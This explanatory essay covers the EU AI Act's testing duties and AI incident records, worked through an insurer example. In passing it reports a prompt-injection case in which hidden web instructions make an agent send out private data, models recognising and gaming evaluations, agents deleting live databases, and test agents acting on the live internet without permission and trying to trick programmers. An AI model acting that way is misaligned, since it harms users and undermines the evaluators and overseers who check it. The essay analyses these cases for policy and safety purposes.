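The act defines high-risk systems mainly through two lists. Annex I covers products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. A sepsis model sold in Europe would probably fall under it. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. It covers only part of the insurance business:

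| The insurer's use of AI | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Chatbot that answers questions about flood claims | No |
| Tool that sets prices for home insurance | No |
| Tool that assesses risks or sets prices for individuals who apply for life or health insurance | Yes |
| Tool that ranks applicants for jobs as claims handlers | Yes, as a hiring tool |

The claims chatbot is therefore outside the rules for high-risk systems, although a wrong answer about a deadline could make a customer lose a whole claim. The insurer must still make sure customers know they are talking to an AI system, a duty that has applied since August 2026.

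A developer may also conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though its use is on the Annex III list. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the developer must then record its reasons before selling the system, and the authorities can ask to see them. This resembles the self-classification that lets American agencies avoid testing, but the act's exemption is not open to systems that profile individuals, as a tool for pricing health insurance almost certainly does.

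### How the act divides the work

For a high-risk system, the main duties look like this:

| Task | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests before sale, against measures and thresholds set in advance | No general duty to test |
| Instructions | Writes them, including the system's accuracy and known limits | Follows them |
| Data | Checks the quality of training and test data | Makes sure the data it enters are relevant and representative, as far as it controls them |
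| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Assigns people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| After launch | Collects and analyzes information about performance | Monitors the system; reports risks and serious incidents |
| Records | Keeps technical documentation and builds in automatic logs | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |

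The duties in the deployer's column come from Article 26, which the amendment did not change. The insurer must also stop using its health insurance tool if it has reason to think the tool is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions. As a financial company, it can meet the monitoring duty by following its industry's existing governance rules.

Article 26 doesn't require the insurer to check the tool on its own applicants before using it, whereas American bank supervisors expect large banks to validate the models they buy. Monitoring the tool during use is a slower way to find errors. Suppose a tool predicts 10 deaths a year among 5,000 life insurance customers, but the true average is seven, so the customers pay too much. Chance alone typically moves the yearly count by about three, so one year's deaths would not reveal the error. After five years there would be about 35 deaths instead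 of the predicted 50, a gap roughly twice as large as chance usually produces. By then the insurer may have replaced the tool. It could have found the error in weeks by running the tool on old applications with known outcomes.

The duty to assign competent people comes closest to requiring evaluation skill, because someone who can't recognize a wrong price can't oversee a pricing tool. But the act sets no exam or minimum qualification, so an insurer could send a manager on a short course and consider the duty met.

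Article 27 adds an assessment of effects on people's rights. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first using the tool, the insurer must describe:

- how it will use the tool, for how long and how often
- which people the tool could affect, and how it could harm them
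- who will oversee the tool
- what the insurer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

It must send the results to the authorities. In similar cases, it may reuse an earlier assessment or one by the developer.

The amendment requires the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, to produce a questionnaire for these assessments. It also lets deployers reuse parts of the privacy assessments they already do. This will save time, but an insurer could complete the questionnaire without measuring whether the tool overcharges anyone.

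### When a deployer takes on a developer's duties

The act calls developers "providers", a term that includes companies that build an AI system for their own use under their own name. If the insurer builds a tool for pricing health insurance on top of a bought language model, it is both provider and deployer from the start.

A company that buys a finished system can also become its provider. Under Article 25, this happens if it does any of the following:

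- puts its own name on a high-risk system
- substantially modifies a high-risk system
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk, for example by using an office chatbot to rank job applicants.

A modification is substantial if the developer's original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance with the act or changes the system's purpose. Entering the insurer's own price limits on a settings page would presumably not count, but retraining the tool on ten years of the insurer's claims might. The Commission must write guidelines on Articles 25 and 26, which could settle some of the cases in between.

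Once Article 25 applies, the insurer must do the testing and documentation itself. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), specifies that the original developer must give the insurer technical documentation, a list of known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. A developer that refuses can now be fined. But a developer owes none of this help if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so developers of general-purpose chatbots have good reason to say so in their terms.

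Article 25 can also discourage useful changes. An insurer that retrains a poorly fitting tool on its own customers' data may take on all the developer's duties, which are heavier than the ones it would have if it left the tool unchanged.

### What changed in July 2026

The duties for high-risk systems will start on December 2, 2027 for Annex III and August 2, 2028 for Annex I. They were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

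In the amendment's preamble, the European Union blames the delay on late technical standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. A developer that tests before the standards arrive may have to repeat the work. Countries had until August 2025 to name their supervisors, but about a year later Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* listed only eight of the 27 as having reported a contact point to the Commission, three of them provisionally. Without the delay, careful companies would have spent money on duties that nobody could explain or enforce, while careless ones could have ignored them.

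The delay also has drawbacks. If deployers lack testers mainly because few of them have to test, postponing the duties also postpones a reason to hire. Lewis Silkin warns companies not to use the new dates as a reason to wait, because the required controls take a long time to build. There may also be another delay, because the Commission's guidance on how developers should monitor systems after sale is not due until September 2027, three months before the first duties begin.

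A more lasting objection is that the law exempts many systems already in use. If a developer sells the first copy of a pricing tool before December 2, 2027, the duties for high-risk systems won't apply to that copy or later copies of the same model until the design changes significantly. The exemption covers deployers as well as developers, so an insurer could buy the tool in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26. The exemption is shorter for systems intended for use by public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. Developers will often want to update their products, which limits the exemption, but the exemption also gives them a reason to avoid large improvements or to describe them as small ones.

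The amendment also weakened Article 4, which covers all AI systems and has applied since February 2025. Developers and deployers originally had to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who work with AI. They must now take measures to "support the development" of that literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), from the European think tank Interface, describes the change as an accommodation for smaller companies that found a uniform standard disproportionate. It also finds that organizations still struggle to interpret the duty.

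The softening probably matters little for testing. A claims handler can learn in an afternoon that chatbots invent facts without learning how to design a test. Article 26 will still require deployers of high-risk systems to have competent people oversee them.

The possible fines are much larger than New York's for unaudited hiring software. EdLaw's online copy of the *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives a maximum of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most duties. The higher of the two applies to large companies, and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. The amendment extends the lower limit to *small mid-caps*, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets. For a small mid-cap with €100 million in turnover, the maximum falls from €15 million to €3 million. It is unknown whether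 national authorities will impose fines near these limits.

### Testing at the source or at the point of use

The act gives most of the testing to developers, and a good economic argument for this is that it avoids duplicated work. Suppose 1,000 small companies buy the same hiring tool and each spends 60 hours testing it, about what many pairings in Singapore's trial took. That would total 60,000 hours, or about 35 years of full-time work, much of it on the same tests. The developer could run those tests once, with access to the model and its training data and with specialists the buyers can't afford.

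This works only if buyers can rely on what the developer finds. Developers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance with no outside assessor, except for biometric systems such as face recognition. A vendor's figures can be far from independent results, as they were for Epic's sepsis model.

Anthropic offers a harder test of the argument, because few developers have more evaluation staff or better access to their own models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through *misalignment*, the pursuit of goals the company did not intend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this claim in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly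 because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for a second review, in November, of the risk that AI will automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

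More staff would not necessarily have produced a convincing answer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may have taught models to do well on the tests. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes. A model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test could pass the developer's tests and still misbehave when the insurer uses it.

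The insurer has no access to the model's internal workings and would do far worse than Anthropic at looking for hidden goals, so none of this justifies handing the work to deployers. METR's reviews support having outsiders with good access check the developer's tests, but they are weak evidence about ordinary products, because measuring whether a pricing tool predicts claims is much easier than measuring whether a model would deceive its makers.

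The opposing argument is that harm depends on how a system is used, which only the deployer sees. The developer of a hiring tool cannot know that one customer will ignore every applicant ranked below the top ten, or that another's recruiters never question the ranking. The European Union partly accepts this argument in the amendment's preamble, recognizing that deployers' actions can also cause biased results.

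But many deployers could not do much testing. Most companies in the EU are small or medium-sized, and most of those have fewer than 50 employees. The European Union says data show that the old AI literacy duty burdened smaller companies in particular, but it gives no figures. A duty to train staff is also much lighter than a duty to test systems. Nobody seems to have measured how many small European companies could test a system they bought. The nearest evidence comes from the United States, where independent hospitals test their prediction models much less often than hospitals that belong to larger systems. Even so, Article 26 makes no exception for small deployers, and much of the amendment's relief for smaller companies simplifies paperwork for those that develop AI.

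Developers and buyers could save time by splitting the testing. If the developer of the hiring tool spent 1,000 hours on the common tests and each of the 1,000 buyers spent ten hours on its own tests, the total would fall from 60,000 hours to 11,000. In ten hours, a buyer could run 50 of its past applications and slip in a few wrong rankings to see whether recruiters notice. Even if all 50 cases passed, the failure rate could still be about 6%, but the test could reveal that the software misreads a field in the company's records. A large insurer that prices thousands of health policies should do much more. To require this split, the act would need to add a short test before use to Article 26 and an outside check of the developer's results.

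Checking for bias is harder to share. The amendment's new Article 4a lets deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias when no other data would do, but doesn't require them to. One condition is that no other party may receive or access the data, so small insurers could not pool their applicants' records the way small hospitals could pool sepsis cases. A trade association could instead send each insurer the same testing software and collect only the totals for each group, provided the groups were large enough that nobody could identify an applicant.

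## Where recorded AI failures began

The AI Act gives most of the testing to developers, which works best if most failures begin with them. The insurer's chatbot might tell a customer that she has 60 days to report a flood when her policy allows 30. If the chatbot had the right clause and misread it, the model failed. If the search tool supplied last year's booklet, the insurer's setup failed. If a claims handler approved the answer without opening the policy, the failure was in how people used the system.

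An AI failure can have several causes at once. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes, which can include *system factors* such as training data, *contextual factors* such as the agent's task and tools, and *cognitive errors* such as misunderstanding a request. In one of their examples, hidden instructions on a web page trick an agent into sending a user's private data to a stranger. Either better filtering of what the agent reads or blocking its access to suspicious sites could have prevented this.

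These categories don't correspond neatly to organizations. Ezell and colleagues count the system prompt as a system factor because they assume the developer writes it, but the insurer wrote its own.

### How the databases collect cases

Sean McGregor began work in 2018 on what became the AI Incident Database, which he modeled on the aviation industry's accident records. Anyone can submit a news article through a web form. Editors review the articles, group those about the same event and record the alleged developer, deployer and victims. An incident is an alleged harm or near-harm that involves an AI system. A deployer can be an organization or an individual, such as a hospital that runs a sepsis model or a scammer who uses a deepfake.

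*Incident 1658*, a typical entry in the AI Incident Database, concerns court filings for the insurance company State Farm that cited nonexistent cases. The entry lists Iqidis, the company behind the legal research tool Irys, as a developer, and a law firm and one of its lawyers as deployers. It lists the opposing homeowner and "judicial integrity" among the harmed parties. The only cause given in the summary is that the lawyer used Irys and failed to verify some citations.

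MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to read the database's reports and label each incident in five ways, including how serious the harm was, which stage of the system's life it stemmed from and whether it was intentional (MIT AI Risk Repository, *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). The tracker adds no cases of its own, so it also lacks any failure the database missed.

### What the counts show about developers and deployers

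Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analyzed all 962 incidents that the database held in March 2025, along with 4,743 related reports. Their figures imply this breakdown:

| Developer and deployer | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Known, and the same | Almost 45% |
| Known, and different | About 27% |
| Only one of them known | About 19% |
| Neither known | 9.4% |

Organizations known to have run somebody else's AI account for roughly 260 incidents, or 27%. In 37% of those, a government body ran the system and members of the public suffered the harm. A third of these cases involved the police.

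Large technology companies were involved in 68% of the incidents where the developer and deployer were the same. Many of these cases concern social media, and 41 are Tesla crashes. Companies of this size can afford testers, so this group, the largest in the table, is poor evidence that deployers lack the skill to test. It also doesn't show that the model was at fault, because a company can set up its own system badly. About 80% of the cases where neither the developer nor the deployer is known involve deepfakes, often in scams, and scammers have no reason to test for harm to their victims.

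The developer is unknown in almost half of incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*. In the analysis by Richards and colleagues, the share was at most 28.5%, since both parties were known in 71.5% of incidents. The database's case numbers have since passed 1,800, and the developer may be unknown more often in newer cases. The two projects may also treat vague entries differently.

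Among incidents involving the ten most frequently reported developers, OpenAI accounts for 14% and Meta for 10%. OpenAI's incident count rose sharply in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, possibly just because millions of people had started using it.

### How reliable the labels are

The MIT team checked its automated labels in a pilot. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified ten incidents and then settled their disagreements. The team compared eight language models' classifications with the agreed answers. For ratings with a natural order, it used a score where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

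Agreement between the two reviewers was only 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the risk level under the EU's AI Act. Four of the eight models scored below zero against the agreed answers on risk level. The team then clarified the instructions, with suggestions from Claude Opus 4.6. Afterward, that model matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on all five kinds of label.

That result is promising but weak. The team improved the instructions using the same ten incidents it used to measure the improvement, so the model may do worse on new cases. Ten incidents are also too few to measure agreement precisely. The team plans to confirm performance in a larger study with a separate set of incidents.

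Every model did well on the causal labels, but the reviewers and the models worked from the same press reports. If a journalist misunderstood the cause of a failure, the reviewers and models could agree perfectly on the wrong label.

Accurate descriptions of the same incident can also point to different causes. An AI-generated label in the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Case Law Submitted in California Insurance Lawsuit* (2026) attributes the State Farm filings to a system that "malfunctioned by hallucinating false case law". (The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, notes that its monitor doesn't represent its official views.) The AI Incident Database emphasizes the lawyer's failure to check. A researcher counting model failures would include the case based on the OECD's label but might leave it out based on the database's summary.

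### Why counting cannot settle the question

The press prefers surprising and controversial failures, and almost all the articles in the database are in English. A few people submit many of the articles. According to Richards and colleagues, one of these people said they stopped looking for more articles on an incident when they ran out of time or found nothing new.

Uneven news coverage can make the recorded pattern the opposite of the real one. Suppose journalists report 20% of the failures that begin at famous AI developers, but only 2% of those that begin at deployers such as insurers and county hospitals. If a database of those reports listed 200 developer failures and 50 deployer failures, the actual totals would be 1,000 and 2,500. Developers would appear to have four times as many failures as deployers, when they actually had fewer than half as many.

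Nobody knows how many AI systems are in use either, so the counts can't be turned into failure rates. If one chatbot has 40 recorded incidents and 100 million users, and another has 10 incidents and one million users, the second has 25 times as many incidents per user.

Companies could fill some of these gaps, but McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, points out that a detailed record of what went wrong could become evidence against them in a lawsuit. Governments could collect the records, but McGregor expects powerful companies to resist anything that increases their liability, and suggests starting with security incidents.

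The database's editors have tried to collect official responses from the companies involved. Of 163 reports they had tagged as responses, Richards and colleagues found only five that were official and volunteered, and none explained what the company would do differently. Other companies shifted the blame when journalists asked. After Epic's sepsis model performed poorly, for instance, a spokesperson pointed out that customers could tailor the model to their own practice.

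Even a company willing to investigate a failure needs the right records. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep logs of what an agent did, documentation of the system and information about the tools the agent used. With the logs from the flood conversation, the insurer, unlike a newspaper reader, could see which booklet the chatbot had received and repeat the question with the right one.

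### Six incidents compared

Individual cases are more informative when they are detailed enough to show what a deployer could have tested. Most of the accounts below come from one of the parties or from journalists, and the pizza case rests on claims in a lawsuit.

| Incident | Who built the system | Who ran it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset of a live database, July 2026 | Anthropic (the agent) and Prisma (the database tool) | A programmer with a personal project | The agent gave the tool the wrong database to erase |
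| State Farm's court filings, 2026 | Iqidis | An outside law firm | The filings cited cases that do not exist |
| Cursor's support chatbot | Anysphere, with an unidentified company's model | Anysphere | The chatbot invented a login policy |
| Pizza deliveries, lawsuit of 2026 | The maker of Dragontail | A Pizza Hut franchisee | Deliveries allegedly became slower |
| Binance theft, October 2026 | Binance (underlying model not disclosed) | Binance | Thieves used an internal AI tool to reach other systems |
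| Security evaluations, July 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute | AI agents acted on the live internet without permission |

The AI Incident Database's *Prisma* describes a Claude Opus 5 coding agent that was repairing the structure of a programmer's database. The agent used a Prisma command that needs a second, disposable database for its calculations, but gave it the address of the live database, and the command deleted all 22 tables. The programmer, who had given the agent access to the live data, later recovered or rebuilt most of it.

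Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues that such losses are failures of the database tool, not the agent. Prisma's tool erased the disposable database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation, and the only warning against entering the live database's address was in the documentation. Madden works for Prisma and was promoting a new version without automatic erasure, but the argument is sound, though incomplete, because a tool that can erase a database after one wrong setting is also dangerous when people use it.

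Similar losses have involved other setup mistakes. Two weeks earlier, an engineer asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for sample data to use in local tests, according to the AI Incident Database's *Software developers*. The project's test settings pointed to the live database, and the agent emptied it while cleaning up. In Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, a company reports that its agent had worked in a leftover folder containing a password with full control of the live database.

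A programmer could catch this kind of mistake by trying the job on a copy of the database, but if the agent makes the mistake in 2% of runs, 20 trials would have only about a 33% chance of showing it. Checking which passwords the agent can reach takes a few minutes and works however rare the mistake is. This check is ordinary system administration, and many organizations with no AI evaluator have someone who can do it.

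CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* reports that Jacquelene Robinson, one of State Farm's outside lawyers, found seven citations to nonexistent cases across eight filings. Robinson had thought that the AI tool, Irys, was connected to her firm's subscription to Westlaw, a legal database, and that it checked citations itself. The homeowner's lawyers discovered the errors. State Farm's lead lawyer in the case wrote that he had not known AI was used.

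The model invented the cases, but a lawyer with no training in evaluation could have caught them by looking up each citation. The same check would have exposed Deloitte's invented references. The firm could also have asked the vendor whether Irys checks citations. State Farm had only hired the firm that used the software. Its spokesperson did not answer when CalMatters asked whether the company checks law firms' AI policies before hiring them.

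The support chatbot case is the closest to the insurer's. Anysphere's chatbot for the coding tool Cursor told customers about a login policy that didn't exist, and some canceled their subscriptions. A deployer can test for this by asking the chatbot questions that the deployer's documents don't answer and counting how often it makes something up. If it did so 5% of the time, 100 such questions would have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one made-up answer. Anysphere makes AI products, so it probably had people who could have run this test, but the database's short entry has no information on whether they did.

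Chaac Pizza Northeast, which runs about 111 restaurants, alleges that the Dragontail delivery system cost it more than $100 million. According to its lawsuit, the system's link to the delivery company DoorDash led drivers to wait and collect several orders at once. A one-month trial in ten restaurants could have revealed slower deliveries, and measuring delivery times takes only a clock and a spreadsheet. But the chain had made the system mandatory, so Chaac would have had to install it regardless of the results.

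The thieves who stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance spent months preparing, according to Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. They got malware onto one engineer's computer through a tampered programming tool and onto another's through a fake job interview. On October 20, they used the second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of systems belonging to two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets. They carried out the theft nine days later.

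In its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, Binance blamed a compromised laptop and did not mention AI, so anyone classifying the theft that day would have had no reason to call it an AI incident. The label is still debatable. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that the AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

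Security testers could have started with an ordinary engineer's account and checked what the AI tool let them reach. It is unclear whether this would have stopped the theft, because public reports don't explain how the thieves used the tool. The tool may have had too much access, or it may only have saved the thieves time. Binance had security staff and had blocked 57 suspected North Korean threats that year, so a lack of specialists doesn't convincingly explain the theft. Its specialists may never have examined the AI tool, or may have done so and missed a weakness.

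On July 26, during tests of hacking ability at the UK AI Security Institute, AI agents began taking actions on the live internet that the testers had not allowed. The database counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In many of them, the agents allegedly tried to trick real programmers into accepting malicious code. Also in July, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were evaluating reached the systems of outside companies.

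These incidents are strong counterexamples to the idea that AI failures begin with unskilled deployers. Specialists in testing AI were running the systems, and two of the organizations had built the models themselves. The models' behavior and the access they had during the tests both contributed to the incidents. An insurer testing a claims chatbot would very probably not have discovered this behavior, and trying to provoke it without an isolated network would have been reckless.

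The institute's case is also the best example among the six of an organization limiting harm. The institute detected and contained the activity through monitoring, not a test before use, and nobody has identified any resulting damage. However, the evaluation itself had created the danger. The Department of Veterans Affairs offers a clearer example of testing before launch, since it ran a trial of suicide-risk software and dropped the software before full use. Incident databases rarely contain such decisions, because a product that never launches seldom causes harm or makes the news.

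### Frequent harms and rare, severe ones

False citations are frequent, and each one usually does limited damage. According to CalMatters, a researcher in Paris has collected 1,922 court cases, mostly from the United States, that contain AI-invented material. Invented support policies and wrong answers about office hours are similar failures. The Binance theft was a rare and severe failure, although partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets by November 3.

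The insurer needs different methods for the two. If its chatbot gives a seriously wrong answer in 2% of 50,000 conversations a year, it makes 1,000 such errors, and at $200 each they cost $200,000 to put right. A sample of 200 conversations has a 98% chance of including at least one. Testing for these errors requires knowing the policies, choosing a fair sample and grading the answers consistently. Thousands of ordinary organizations need these skills, because each has its own documents and customers.

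Now suppose that one conversation in 50,000 lets a stranger download every customer's file, at a cost of $20 million. This would happen about once a year and do 100 times as much damage as all the wrong answers combined, yet 500 test conversations would have only a 1% chance of revealing it. The insurer would do better to have a security specialist try to break in, and to restrict what the chatbot can open, no matter how a customer phrases the request. It should also have a person approve large payments, keep backups that the chatbot cannot erase, and practice switching the system off.

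Security specialists are expensive, but the insurer may need one for only a few weeks a year and can hire an outside firm. Developers and government institutes should do most of the searching for dangerous tendencies in the model itself, because they have better access and can run the tests in isolation. Even they did not fully contain their tests in July, so the insurer should plan for a model that does something its developer did not foresee.

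Small failures can also lead to large ones. According to the AI Incident Database, researchers found 31,088 different passwords and other secrets in settings files that Anthropic's Claude Code had saved and programmers had then published. Of these, 5,343 still worked. Judged only by the damage so far, this incident would be minor. Most of the working secrets may never cause any harm, but a single one could give someone access to a company's customer records.

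How much damage a mistake does therefore depends largely on what the system can access. An agent that erases a copy of a database wastes a few minutes, but it can destroy a business if it has the password to the live database. As long as the insurer's chatbot only answers questions, its most useful testers are claims handlers, who can recognize a wrong answer. Before the insurer lets the chatbot change customers' records or pay claims, it should bring in someone who knows how to attack it.
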